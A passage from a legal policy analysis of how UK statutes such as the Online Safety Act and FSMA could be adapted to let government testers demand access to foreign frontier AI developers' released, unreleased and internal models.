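The internal model is harder to cover in this way. Researchers in London may use it every day, but they probably do not count as UK users under the Online Safety Act, which leaves out people acting in the course of the provider's business. The Act also exempts internal business services such as company intranets. Its purpose is to protect people from what they encounter online, so it has little reason to cover a company's private tools. The researchers' work could, however, connect the model to the UK under the investment Act's asset test. Ministers reviewing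 an investment care about valuable technology whether or not the public can use it.

The table treats each test as if Parliament had borrowed it for an access power. It does not cover which chatbots the Online Safety Act now regulates.

| Test borrowed | Released models | New model before release | Internal-only model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online Safety Act: UK users or target market | Linked | Not linked, unless it counts as a change to an existing service | Not linked |
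| Online Safety Act: usable in the UK and harmful | Depends on the risk | Not linked | Not linked |
| UK GDPR: UK establishment, offer to people in the UK, or monitoring | Linked | Linked if London staff work on it | Linked if London staff work on it |
| Investment Act: links of the recipient | Probably linked | Probably linked | Probably linked |
| Investment Act: use of the asset | Linked | Linked if London staff use it in their work | Linked if London staff use it in their work |
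| Digital markets: activity and turnover | Linked if turnover is high enough | Only as part of an existing activity | Unlikely |

The row on the recipient's links includes "probably" because it is unclear whether the Delaware parent carries on business in the UK by selling through its website. The conditions about London staff have a different weakness, which is that the model would lose its link to the UK if the company moved the relevant researchers to California, even though the model itself had not changed.

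### Attaching the link to the developer

Parliament could require access from any frontier developer that carries on business in the UK or supplies any AI model to people there. The model AISI wanted to test would not need its own UK link. The supply test would prevent the Delaware parent from arguing over its website, and both the new model and the internal one would be covered while still in development.

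This would be a very broad claim. If the example company built a model for the US military on American machines while selling an unrelated chatbot to British customers, the chatbot sales would entitle British officials to demand access to the military model. The US government would certainly object. Other countries could also pass the same law, and a developer with customers in fifty countries might then have to give fifty governments access to every model before release.

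Narrowing the Act itself would be better than relying on ministers to promise to use the power sparingly. Parliament could apply the Act only to models above a set level of capability and exempt those made for foreign governments. It could also limit notices to black-box access.

A developer could escape an access notice by leaving the UK market. Smaller companies already do this under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI site for making fake nude images, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. The regulator took into account that the company had blocked visitors from the UK. Ofcom (2025) still keeps sites that have restricted UK access on a watchlist. A leading AI company would lose far more by leaving, but a developer with few British customers might rather block UK visitors than undergo a government test.

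### Using intended supply to the UK

Parliament could instead base the test on the ban on cartels and cover any model that its developer intends to supply to people in the UK. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already uses supply to the UK as its test for some cloud services. A test of intended supply would connect the notice to an activity that the UK plainly has an interest in regulating, and would exclude the American military model.

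Officials would struggle to prove what a developer intended. A developer could launch the new model in the United States, decide on a British launch the following day, and truthfully say until then that it had no settled plan. If it had already settled on a British launch, its internal documents might show this, but officials would need another power to get them.

Parliament could reverse the burden of proof by presuming that a developer whose last model went on sale in the UK will sell its next one there too, unless the developer undertakes in writing to keep it off the UK market for a fixed period. Or Parliament could make intention irrelevant by forbidding anyone to supply a frontier model in the UK until AISI has had, say, 30 days to test it. The developer would then have a commercial reason to ask for the test.

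Either rule could leave British customers waiting for a product that Americans already had. The delay would also protect them less than it seems to, because a criminal abroad could use the American release to attack a British hospital. Neither rule would cover an internal model.

### Using risk to people in the UK

The case of that hospital is the best argument for a test based on risk. A model can harm people in Britain even if its developer has no British customers, staff or office, so risk is the only one of these links that could cover a developer that never enters the UK market. It could also cover an internal model that might escape its developer's control.

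AISI tests a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so officials usually can't prove the danger before they get access. The Act would have to let them demand access on reasonable suspicion, perhaps based on the computing power used in training or on the results of the developer's earlier models. Given AISI's finding about how fast cyber abilities are growing, officials could reasonably suspect almost any new frontier model.

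The test would then exclude hardly anyone. A Chinese laboratory with no connection to Britain would have to open its unreleased models to AISI because they were powerful. Lord Rodger had something close to this in mind when he called such laws objectionable and futile. Parliament could still pass such a law, but it would be claiming authority over the world's frontier AI industry.

The developer-based rule, with the exemptions above, looks like the best of the three. It would cover all of the example company's models without requiring officials to prove a launch plan or a danger in advance. Adding a risk test for developers outside the rule would achieve little. Those with nothing in Britain have the least reason to comply, and any that later entered the market would come under the rule anyway.

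The largest remaining gap would be for developers that sell nothing in Britain but publish their weights for anyone to download. Parliament could define publication as supply, which would let notices cover a developer's later models once it had published one. Even without that definition, AISI could download the published weights, so the lack of a notice would matter only before release.

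## Whom Ofcom can require to give information, and documents held abroad

A UK-link test determines which foreign companies a regime covers. An access power would also have to specify who can receive a notice and what recipients must do. The Online Safety Act is a useful model for both because it lets Ofcom demand information from several kinds of company, require them to test their systems and, in some cases, watch the tests remotely.

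### Who can receive a notice

Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom may send an information notice to:

1. the provider of a user-to-user or search service;
2. the provider of an internet service that shows pornography covered by the Act's separate rules;
3. anyone who provides an "ancillary service" in relation to a regulated service;
4. anyone who provides an "access facility" in relation to a regulated service;
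5. anyone who was in one of those four classes at the time the information relates to;
6. anyone else who appears to Ofcom to have the information, or to be able to generate or obtain it.

Section 100 of the Online Safety Act does not limit the first class to providers of regulated services, and the Act's definition of a user-to-user service does not mention the UK. On this wording, Ofcom can ask a foreign provider how many UK users it has before anyone knows whether the service has a UK link. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) describes the class more narrowly, as providers of regulated services.

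Section 144 of the Online Safety Act defines an ancillary service as one that directly or indirectly facilitates the provision of a regulated service, or that displays or promotes content relating to it. Examples include payment services, search engines and advertising technology. Section 146 defines an access facility as any service, infrastructure or apparatus that lets users reach a regulated service, if its provider could withdraw or alter it to impede access by UK users. Its examples are internet access services and app stores. According to the *Online Safety Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023), courts can order these businesses to withdraw their services from a provider that breaks the Act, or to block access to it. Section 100 uses the same definitions so that Ofcom can also ask these businesses for information.

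Neither set of examples mentions cloud hosts, but neither is exhaustive. A company that rents out the computers on which a social network runs would probably fit both definitions, because it is surely facilitating the network and could cut off British users by switching the computers off. Each definition requires a regulated service, however, so the host of a chatbot outside the Act could receive a notice only as a member of the sixth class.

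### What the recipient must do

Ofcom may demand any information that it needs to carry out its online safety functions, or to decide whether to use them. It does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law, because the permitted purposes include research and preparing guidance. This makes the power closer to AISI's work than the SFO's power in *KBR* is, because the SFO's power depended on an investigation into fraud.

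A recipient may have to "obtain or generate" information, so it can't refuse just because the answer is not in its files. It may have to collect figures from elsewhere, work them out or run a test. The Act doesn't expressly say that a notice can require a test, but Ofcom infers this from the clause on remote viewing, which refers to tests "of a kind required by" a notice. The inference looks sound, since those words would be pointless if no notice could require a test.

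Ofcom plans to set the parameters of each test and may supply the data. It would normally use a separate test environment rather than the live service, and it does not expect to require open-ended or continuous testing. It may ask for a test to be repeated, for example to check whether a fix has worked. It usually wants a summary of the results.

The main limit on Ofcom's power to require information is that its use must be proportionate to what Ofcom will do with the information. Under its guidance, Ofcom weighs factors such as the cost to the recipient, the recipient's size and whether the information is available elsewhere. A company could therefore challenge a notice that required months of engineering work to answer a minor question. It can also withhold legally privileged material, such as confidential advice from its lawyers.

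Section 102 requires the notice to describe the information, explain why Ofcom needs it, set a deadline and warn of the consequences of not complying. The recipient must comply with the notice and give answers that are accurate in all material respects. If the recipient produces a document, Ofcom may ask the recipient's present or former officers to explain it.

Ofcom can require remote viewing only from the first four classes, and must give at least seven days' notice. The recipient must let an authorised person watch its systems working in real time, or a test as it happens. Ofcom thinks sharing a screen on a video call will generally be enough, and expects to reserve the power for more serious or complex cases. Its powers to audit and inspect apply only at premises in the UK, but it can require remote viewing from a company with no UK premises.

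The Act gives no reason for exempting the other two classes. The likely reason is that remote viewing concerns the systems "used by a service", which only people who currently run or support a service have. A former provider may have dismantled them. The sixth class could include a university researcher or a former employee, for whom a live inspection would be far more intrusive than a written question. Oddly, Ofcom could apparently make someone in the sixth class run a test and send in the results, but could not insist on watching.

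### What section 204 adds for companies and documents abroad

Section 204 of the Online Safety Act extends some of these powers beyond the UK. The Act's references to an internet service, a user-to-user service or a search service include services provided from abroad. An American company that runs a social network can therefore receive a notice in its own name, and the argument that KBR, Inc won on would fail.

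An information notice can also require documents held outside the UK. A British company therefore can't refuse to produce its files because they are on a server in Virginia, but the rule does not itself let Ofcom send a notice to the server's owner. For British companies, the rule probably only removes a doubt, since the SFO kept a similar power over them after *KBR*, even though its Act has no such clause.

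Ofcom can require someone outside the UK to attend an interview, but only while investigating whether a provider has broken certain duties. It can require this only of the provider itself, if the provider is an individual, or of the provider's present or former officers, partners and employees. The power does not cover an engineer who works for the provider's cloud host, whether in the UK or abroad. Ofcom may interview people abroad by video.

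None of these rules expressly allows Ofcom to send an information notice to a third party abroad. Section 100 covers foreign payment firms, app stores and cloud hosts only if a court would read it as applying to third parties abroad.

### Whether a foreign cloud host is covered

Suppose an American cloud company hosts a regulated social network on machines in Oregon. The company runs no regulated service of its own and has no office in the UK. Ofcom asks it, by notice, for records that only it has.

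The host would rely on the presumption against extraterritorial effect and point out that the sixth class closely resembles the "any other person" of *KBR*. It would add that Parliament plainly considered foreign reach when it wrote this Act. Section 204 lists what the Act covers abroad, but does not include third parties. Sections 144 and 146 let a court make orders against people who provide ancillary services or access facilities "from within or outside the United Kingdom", but section 100 omits those words.

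Ofcom could reply that the same words show what kind of people Parliament had in mind. Ofcom must produce evidence that a foreign payment firm serves a website before a court can order the firm to stop. It would be strange if Ofcom could seek the order but not first ask the firm for that evidence. The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly about the CMA's powers in the carmakers' case. The host's best answer is that section 100 borrows only the definition of an ancillary service, and the words about foreign providers are in a different subsection.

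Two other parts of the Act offer limited help on whether an information notice can reach a foreign host. Section 204 allows Ofcom to bring civil proceedings to enforce certain decisions "whether or not the person is in the United Kingdom". Ofcom can address such a decision to anyone who ignores an information notice, which suggests that some of these people are abroad. But the clause would still serve a purpose if the only people abroad it covered were providers. The Act also lets Ofcom post a notice to a provider anywhere in the world, whereas for other foreign companies it refers to an office or another place in the UK. The host could argue that Parliament therefore expected third parties to be in the UK. However, the rule for those companies specifically covers ones with no UK office, and Ofcom can use email in any case.

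Ofcom clearly believes that at least some foreign third parties are covered. In its guidance, Ofcom says it may require remote viewing from a recipient with no UK premises, provided the recipient is in one of the first four classes, which include providers of ancillary services and access facilities. The guidance does not bind a court.

Ofcom probably has the better case against this host. The host supports a regulated service, a court could make an order against it, and the penalty for ignoring the notice is civil.

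The case is much weaker against a foreign host that supports no regulated service and falls only within the sixth class. Ofcom could not seek a restriction order against it, so Ofcom would have no wider power for the information power to match. Ofcom would be seeking evidence from a foreign third party whose own compliance was not in question, as the SFO did in *KBR*. The civil penalty would help Ofcom's case, but a court would probably still hold that the host was outside the Act.

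### The penalties for ignoring a notice

Section 109 of the Online Safety Act makes it an offence to fail to comply with an information notice. It is also an offence to knowingly or recklessly give false information, or to encrypt or destroy information to keep it from Ofcom, and a court can imprison an individual for up to two years for either of these. Section 205 applies the offences to acts "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", and counts a failure to act as an act. A provider in California that ignores a notice therefore commits a crime under UK law, and prosecutors may bring the case anywhere in the UK.

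These offences apply only when Ofcom gives the notice to the provider of the service it concerns. A cloud host that ignores a notice about its customer's social network commits no offence under section 109. It could still commit one under section 112 by intentionally obstructing an official who is copying a document. A provider that simply fails to answer can be prosecuted only if Ofcom has issued a formal decision ordering it to comply, the deadline has passed, and Ofcom has not fined it for the same failure.

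Civil penalties apply more widely. Under section 130 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can begin enforcement against anyone who fails to comply with an information notice, and the process can end with an order to take particular steps, a fine or both. Ofcom's *How to comply with the Online Safety Act* warns that a late or incomplete answer can count as a failure. Schedule 13 of the Act sets a lower maximum fine for recipients who do not provide the regulated service in question.

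| Recipient | Can Ofcom require remote viewing? | Is ignoring the notice a crime? | Maximum civil fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a regulated service | Yes | Yes | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Provider of an ancillary service or access facility | Yes | No | £18 million |
| Someone formerly in one of those classes | No | Probably not | Probably £18 million |
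| Anyone else | No | No | £18 million |

An £18 million fine is small for a large cloud company. Ofcom may also find it harder to add a daily fine, because it can do so only if it has ordered the recipient to take steps to comply. Under section 133, those steps must relate to the design or operation of a regulated service. A company hosting an unregulated service could argue that answering questions about that service is not such a step. If that argument succeeded, Ofcom could impose only a single fine.

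Ofcom acts on ignored notices. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* records provisional decisions in September 2026 against Web Prime Inc and the provider of the adult site Porntrex, partly for failing to respond to information requests. Both are providers, so neither case would show the extent of Ofcom's powers against a third party.

### An access power copied from section 100

If Parliament copied this wording into an AI statute, replacing user-to-user services with AI services and Ofcom's functions with model testing, the example company's Delaware parent would be a provider because it offers its released models to the public through its website. An equivalent of section 204 would cover the parent even though it is in the United States.

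The notice would go to the provider and could ask for any information that officials needed for their functions, so it would not have to concern a released model. If those functions covered unreleased models, AISI could demand the parent's test results for the new model and documents about the internal one. It could also ask when the parent planned to launch in Britain, which would help to prove intended supply.

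AISI would find it harder to test the new model itself. The remote viewing clause covers systems that a service uses and information that a service generates, and a model still in the laboratory may not be part of any service. The duty to generate information could partly solve this, since AISI could design a test and require the parent to run it. But Ofcom accepts that it cannot directly control a service under section 100, and that the company's employees would carry out any test.

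This is less than black-box access. A tester looking for weaknesses often chooses each prompt based on the last answer, and may need thousands of attempts. Dictating them to an engineer over a video call would be very slow, and AISI would have to trust that the engineer was running the right model with the right settings. To give AISI what it now gets by agreement, Parliament would have to add an express duty to let officials use the model directly. "Information" might cover a copy of the weights, but the parent would have a strong argument that such a demand was disproportionate.

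Section 104 also lets Ofcom appoint a "skilled person" to report on a provider that may be breaking its duties or at risk of breaking them. The provider must pay for the report. The provider, anyone who works for it and anyone who supplies it with relevant services must give the skilled person all the help he or she reasonably requires. If an AI statute let the regulator appoint AISI to this role, reasonable help might well include an account on the new model. The statute would first have to impose safety duties that the developer could break.

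The London subsidiary would be in the sixth class at least, and would have to produce its own documents wherever it kept them. It is less clear whether it would have to try to obtain the parent's documents. If its sales work facilitated the parent's service, it might also count as an ancillary service, and officials could then require remote viewing. During an investigation, officials could use the interview power to summon the parent's engineers from the United States but not the subsidiary's researchers in London, because the researchers work for a company that is not the provider.

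Ofcom could probably send the US cloud host a notice while it hosted the parent's released models. The notice could then also cover the new model, if the same company stored it. Ofcom probably could not send a notice to a host that stored only unreleased models for a developer with no regulated service. Parliament could remove most of the doubt by adding "from within or outside the United Kingdom" to the list of recipients.

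## How financial regulation reaches companies connected to a UK firm

The Online Safety Act has no separate class for a provider's parent or sister companies, so Ofcom must fit each one into a class in section 100. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA) deals with corporate groups directly. A company needs authorisation under FSMA, in effect a licence, to carry on regulated activities in the UK, such as taking deposits or selling insurance. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how all authorised firms behave. Both can demand information from an authorised firm and from people and companies connected with it.

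### From the firm to its connected persons

Section 165 of FSMA lets either regulator send an authorised firm a notice requiring specified information or documents by a reasonable deadline. The regulator doesn't have to suspect the firm of wrongdoing, but it may ask only for what it reasonably requires for its functions under the Act or, if it is the PRA, for what the Bank of England needs to protect financial stability. A firm that has given up its authorisation can still receive a notice.

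The regulator can send the same kind of notice to a connected person. Leaving aside a special rule about funeral plans, this means anyone who is, or was at the relevant time:

- a member of the firm's group;
- a controller of the firm;
- another member of a partnership to which the firm belongs;
- a person listed in Part I of Schedule 15.

The terms "group" and "controller" are broad. *Part XXIX Interpretation* defines a firm's group to include its parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, and any company in which one of these has a "participating interest", which is a long-term shareholding meant to give it control or influence. The Act presumes that a holding of 20% or more is a participating interest. Anyone who holds at least 10% of the shares or votes in the firm or its parent counts as a controller, as does anyone with a smaller stake that gives significant influence over the firm's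 management.

Schedule 15 to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* also counts some individuals as connected persons. If the firm is a company, they include officers, managers and agents of the firm or its parent, but only the firm's own employees. An engineer employed by the parent is therefore not a connected person. The parent's head of research might be, because the Act's definition of a manager includes any employee who exercises managerial functions directly under a director or the chief executive.

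The same Part of the Act gives regulators stronger powers. Under section 166 they can require a report by a "skilled person" on the firm or on any other member of its group that carries on a business. Ofcom can use its version of this power only if there is a possible breach or a risk of one, but Part XI has no such condition. The company and its service providers must give the skilled person all reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so. If there is good reason for a formal investigation, investigators can question employees throughout the group and demand relevant documents from "any person".

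### Companies without a licence

Some companies outside an authorised firm's group can receive a notice. Under section 165, either regulator can require information from anyone who provides any service to an insurer, and the FCA can also require it from service providers to certain investment firms.

For other service providers, including those that serve banks, the PRA has section 165A, which Parliament added through the *Financial Services Act 2010* (2010). Section 165A applies to:

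- the owners and managers of investment funds that hold financial instruments traded in the UK or issued by a UK company;
- companies that provide a service to any authorised firm;
- anyone whom the Treasury prescribes by order;
- persons connected with any of these.

The PRA can use this power only for information that is, or might be, relevant to the stability of the UK financial system. Before it approaches a service provider, it must also judge that the service, or a failure to provide it, would be likely to pose a serious threat to that stability. Unless the matter is urgent, it must warn the recipient, give reasons and allow time for a reply. The Act also required the PRA to publish a Treasury-approved policy before using the power, and the PRA published *The financial stability information power* in June 2014. The policy, which the PRA Rulebook reproduces, treats section 165A as a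 fallback for information that the PRA cannot get through section 165, firms' regular reports or other authorities.

The Treasury can prescribe a class of people by order if it considers that their activities pose, or would be likely to pose, a serious threat to the financial system, or to carry out a recommendation of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the order before it is made, except in an emergency. An emergency order lapses after 28 days, not counting parliamentary breaks of more than four days, unless both Houses approve it.

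### Whether a connected person abroad must answer

Neither section 165 nor section 165A mentions recipients outside the UK. FSMA defines "body corporate" to include foreign companies, so an American parent can be a connected person. But this definition does not show that Parliament meant the regulators to compel such a person to send information from America.

Old guidance in the PRA Rulebook and the FCA Handbook's entry for *connected person* list the same people as the Act and include no territorial limit, so they don't settle whether one applies. No court appears to have decided the question.

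A foreign parent would rely on *R (on the application of KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office*, where the American company was also the parent of a British one. Lord Lloyd-Jones (2021) compared the SFO's power with one in the Companies Act 1985, which expressly let a government department demand documents from foreign companies that carried on business in Great Britain. He thought the absence of similar words from the SFO's Act counted against the SFO. Section 165 also lacks such words.

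The parent could add that FSMA has its own arrangements for international help. Section 169 lets UK regulators use section 165 on behalf of an overseas regulator, and they may consider whether the overseas regulator's country would help them in return. This arrangement looks like a smaller version of the mutual legal assistance system that led to the SFO losing its case.

The severity of the penalty would also help the parent's case. A court can treat anyone who ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse as if they were in contempt of court, which can mean prison. If a company ignores a notice, the court can treat its directors and officers the same way. This is much harsher than the fines BMW faced, though it is not an ordinary criminal offence like the one in *KBR*.

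The regulator has good replies to some of these arguments. In *KBR*, the Supreme Court criticised the High Court for inventing a connection test, whereas Parliament itself wrote the test in FSMA. That test requires a connection with a firm rather than with the UK, but the firm will normally be doing business in the UK. Section 169 is also a weaker substitute than the system in *KBR*, because it covers help that the UK gives and does not set up a procedure for getting evidence from abroad.

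The regulator's best argument comes from the Court of Appeal's reasoning in the carmakers' case that a power to gather evidence should reach as far as the rules it helps enforce. FSMA imposes duties on authorised firms and also on their owners. According to Bank of England guidance, anyone who decides to acquire or increase control over a UK authorised firm must notify the regulator before doing so. Foreign buyers make these notifications too. It would be odd if the regulator could vet an American buyer before the purchase but could not require it to answer questions afterwards.

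The regulator probably has the better case against a foreign parent or major shareholder, though the contempt penalty makes this far from certain. Its case is weaker against a foreign sister company or a former agent, since neither has comparable duties under the Act. Section 165A may reach somewhat further for investment funds, because it depends on where the fund's assets trade, not where its manager lives. But a court could limit it to managers in London who run offshore funds.

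### How the licence puts pressure on the parent

The regulator often doesn't need to win this argument, because it can act against the authorised firm in the UK. One condition of the firm's licence is that the regulator can supervise it effectively, taking its group into account. If a foreign parent withholds information the regulator needs, it can restrict the British firm's business or, in an extreme case, cancel its authorisation. The parent would then lose money in Britain whether or not section 165 applied to it in America. This may be why the question has not reached the courts.

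The regulator doesn't usually start with a formal notice. For investment exchanges, the FCA Handbook's *REC 4.2F Information gathering power on FCA's own initiative* (2013) says the FCA first tries to get the information through an "open, cooperative and constructive relationship", and uses a section 165 notice if that doesn't work.

If the parent is itself a bank or insurer, the UK regulator can also ask the regulator in the parent's home country to get the information. Section 169 lets UK regulators offer help in return. When deciding whether to help, they may consider whether the foreign law has any close parallel in the UK, and may ask the foreign regulator to contribute to the cost. An American agency that applied the same standards to a British access notice could well refuse, especially if the White House objected to the test.

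### The example company without a licence

No frontier developer needs a UK licence to build or supply a model. If Parliament copied section 165 into an AI statute without creating a licence or a register, the power would reach nobody, because there would be no authorised firm for other companies to be connected with. The Delaware parent and its London subsidiary would be connected with each other, but not with any firm the regulator supervised.

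FSMA might already cover the example company in a small way. If a British insurer paid the Delaware parent to use one of its released models, the parent would be providing a service to an insurer. On the wording of section 165, either regulator could then send the parent a notice without showing any threat to financial stability. If the insurer bought the service from the London subsidiary instead, the regulator could certainly send the subsidiary a notice. It would be less clear that the parent was providing the service, and this part of section 165 does not extend to a service provider's connected persons.

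If the customer were a bank, the PRA would have to use section 165A and identify a serious threat to stability. One bank's chatbot is unlikely to pose such a threat, but a model that most large banks relied on might more plausibly do so. The PRA could then also use section 165A on the service provider's connected persons, including its parent.

In all these cases, the regulators could ask only for what they needed to do their own jobs. For example, they could ask how the model handles insurance claims but could hardly justify asking whether it helps people make biological weapons.

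A Treasury order could go considerably further, because the Treasury could prescribe frontier developers as a class. It would have to consider their work likely to pose a serious threat to the financial system, perhaps because their models could break into banks' computers. AISI's findings on cyber abilities would be useful evidence. The order would need no new Act. It could cover the new model and even the internal one, since it would not depend on a model having UK users. The PRA could then demand the developer's own tests of how well those models hack.

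This would stretch a power that Parliament designed for finance. It would also be a poor substitute for access, because the PRA would receive information about risks to the financial system but AISI would get no right to test anything. FSMA's definition of "documents" includes information recorded in any form, so it might include a model's weights, but the PRA would struggle to explain why it needed them. If the PRA sent its notice to the parent in Delaware, the parent could still argue that section 165A did not apply there.

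### The example company with a duty to register

Suppose that anyone who supplies a frontier model to people in the UK, from here or abroad, must register with an AI regulator, and that the regulator has powers over registered companies copied from FSMA. These powers would be fairly easy to draft. Regulations reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service, apply Part XI to "designated firms" by substituting that phrase for "authorised person". They leave out several of section 165's extra categories but keep connected persons.

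The regulator's reach would depend on which company registered. The Delaware parent now sells to British customers through its own website, so it would have to register. It could avoid registering by having the London subsidiary make the UK sales.

| Company or person | If the Delaware parent registers | If the London subsidiary registers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware parent | Covered directly | Connected, but reach abroad uncertain |
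| London subsidiary | Connected and in the UK | Covered directly |
| US investor with 10% of the parent | Connected, but reach abroad uncertain | Connected, but reach abroad uncertain |
| Parent's engineers in the US | Connected, but reach abroad uncertain | Not connected unless they are managers |
| Subsidiary's researchers in London | Probably not connected | Connected and in the UK |

The regulator would clearly be better off if the parent registered. The duty to register would expressly apply to foreign suppliers, so a court would have little difficulty holding that notices to registered companies applied to them too. If the subsidiary registered instead, the parent, which owns the weights, would be only a connected person, and the regulator would face the same uncertainty as under section 165 about whether notices apply to connected persons abroad. Parliament could prevent this by stating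 that they do, or by requiring the developer to register even when another company makes the sales.

Cloud companies often buy stakes in AI developers. A cloud host with 10% of the Delaware parent would be a controller, and therefore a connected person, even if it stored no models. A cloud company that only sold the models through its marketplace would have to register as a supplier, but the developer would not normally be in its group. To reach the developer through that cloud company, the Act would need a rule like section 165's for companies that serve insurers.

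The new and internal models would not need their own link with the UK, because section 165 limits the regulator's requests to those connected with its functions. If the AI regulator's functions included assessing every model that a registered company's group developed, it could ask about both models. If its functions covered only the safety of models on sale in Britain, the parent could reply that the internal model was irrelevant. Under FSMA, for example, the FCA can send notices to some unlicensed people who carry on a "designated activity", but only for its narrower set of functions relating to that activity.

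A power copied from section 165 would give the regulator information but not access to the model. A copy of the skilled person power would come closer, because it might get AISI an account on the new model, as the Online Safety Act's version might. Unlike that version, it would not require the regulator to suspect a breach of any duty first.

A power over registered companies would not cover a developer that ignored the duty to register. FSMA deals with unlicensed business through special investigators, who can require anyone with relevant information to produce documents and give "all assistance" they reasonably can. An AI statute would need a similar power that expressly covers foreign companies.

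Registration would put pressure on the developer only if the regulator could revoke it. A register that any company could join by filling in a form would give officials little more than names and addresses. If staying registered required the whole group to cooperate, the Delaware parent would risk its British sales by refusing a notice.

Removing a popular model from the market would also hurt the British businesses that used it, so the developer might doubt that ministers would do it. A more credible penalty would be to stop the company from launching new models in the UK until it complied, while letting it keep selling its existing ones. Neither penalty would worry a developer with no British customers, which would never have had to register.

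## What a notice to a UK subsidiary can obtain

An authority can avoid the argument about territorial reach by sending its notice to a developer's UK subsidiary, because UK law plainly applies to a company formed in the UK. But the subsidiary may hold little of what the authority wants, and could often reply, as KBR's UK subsidiary did, that its parent holds the rest.

### The developers' British companies

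OpenAI and Anthropic each have a company in London, but British users of ChatGPT and Claude don't contract with either of them.

Companies House's *Company Overview for OPENAI UK LTD (14367667)* shows that OpenAI UK Ltd was formed in September 2022 and lists its business as research and experimental development. City AM's *OpenAI* reports that the company had 55 employees at the end of 2024, up from 19, and later had about 100. However, British consumers contract with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company with its office in San Francisco, under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. British businesses deal with the same company under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026).

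Anthropic Limited was set up in January 2023 and is registered as a software development business, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)*. City AM's *Anthropic* reports that its annual turnover rose from £5 million to £29.5 million. But under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, British business customers contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited. British consumers also contract with the Irish company. Most of the London company's turnover therefore probably comes from other companies in the group paying for its staff's work.

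If Parliament addressed access notices to whichever company contracts with British users, OpenAI's notice would go to California and Anthropic's to Dublin. Anthropic's Irish company might have no more access to an unreleased model than a sales office does. A developer can also change the contracting company by rewriting its terms, so this would be a poor way to decide who receives a notice.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters and a large research base in London. Creditsafe's *Openai Uk Ltd Credit Report* lists a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, incorporated in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so its ultimate parent is now the American company Alphabet. A notice to the British company would probably produce far more than a notice to a sales office. Whether it could give AISI access to a Gemini model would depend on which company holds the weights and the terms on which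 London staff use them.

Meta, Microsoft and xAI are also American developers, so a notice to any British company in their groups would go to an affiliate, not the parent. Officials would have to check each group's contracts and accounts separately, because even OpenAI and Anthropic have made different arrangements.

British subsidiaries may become more useful to officials as their research grows. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. Researchers there will "own key components" of its frontier model development, according to MLex's *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI* (2026). "Own" presumably means "take responsibility for" here, so the British company may not own any models. But these researchers will probably need to use models before release.

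### What the subsidiary holds and what it controls

The subsidiary has any document stored on its own computers, even one that its parent wrote and considers confidential. It can normally also demand work documents that its staff keep on their own devices. In *The Republic of Mozambique v Credit Suisse International and Others*, Knowles (2022) considered officials who had routinely used personal email accounts for state business. He said that where English law governs the relationship between employer and employee, a court will readily find that the employer controls such work documents, even after the employee has left. A London researcher's notes on a new model would therefore be within the subsidiary's control even if she had sent them from a private account.

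Documents the parent holds are harder to get. Most of the case law concerns disclosure in civil lawsuits, where each side must disclose relevant documents within its "control", including documents it has a right to inspect or copy. An access statute would have its own wording, but if Parliament limited notices to documents in the recipient's control or power, as it did for the tax notices in *Jimenez*, courts would probably turn to these cases.

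In the leading case, *Lonrho v Shell* (1980), Lonrho was suing Shell and BP and wanted documents held by their subsidiaries, including one in Mozambique. The House of Lords held that the documents were not within the parents' power. Lord Diplock said that a document is in a company's power only if the company has "a presently enforceable legal right" to inspect it without needing anyone else's consent. Shell and BP could have tried to change the subsidiaries' constitutions or asked the Mozambican company's board for its consent, but the court rules did not require them to do either.

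A subsidiary that wants its parent's documents is in a weaker position than Shell and BP were, because it can't replace its parent's directors if they refuse. The example company's London subsidiary could ask its Delaware parent for the new model's test results, but could do nothing more if the parent refused.

A court can't normally make the subsidiary ask, either. In *The Public Institution for Social Security v Muna Al-Rajaan Al-Wazzan & Ors*, Jacobs (2024) followed an earlier ruling that a court has no power to order a party to use its "best endeavours" to get documents outside its control. For access notices, Parliament could require a UK company to ask its affiliates for documents and report their answers. This would impose little burden, and officials would at least learn which affiliates had refused and why.

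### When a subsidiary might control its parent's documents

The parent may have given the subsidiary a contractual right to some documents. Companies in a group often sign agreements about sharing technology and paying for research. If such an agreement entitled the London subsidiary to see every safety report on a model it worked on, those reports would probably be in its control.

However, a subsidiary's right to demand documents from its parent may not be enough if the right is limited to certain purposes. In *Unilever v Gillette* (1988), a licence agreement let a company demand documents from a US company, but only for developing, making and selling certain products. Using them for anything else would have broken the agreement, and the court refused to order disclosure. Cooper (2026), in *IPJSC v Whiteleave & Others*, treats the case as still good law. A foreign developer could protect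 its documents by writing a similar restriction into its agreement with its London subsidiary.

A party can also have "practical control" of someone else's documents without any legal right to them, if a standing arrangement gives it free access in practice. The most helpful example for UK officials is *Berkeley Square v Lancer* (2021). The claimants were British Virgin Islands companies that owned UK property and ultimately belonged to the President of the United Arab Emirates. The court found that they controlled documents held by a company and an office above them in the structure, because there was an understanding that they would have access. According to the law firm Goodwin (2021), no court had previously held that a subsidiary controlled documents in its parent's custody.

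An arrangement can give a parent control over only some of a subsidiary's documents. In *Pipia v BGEO* (2020), Georgian subsidiaries had refused their British parent open access to their files, but had agreed to provide everything about the claim it was defending. Pinsent Masons explains that ownership alone did not give the parent control, but that the agreement gave it control of the documents about the claim.

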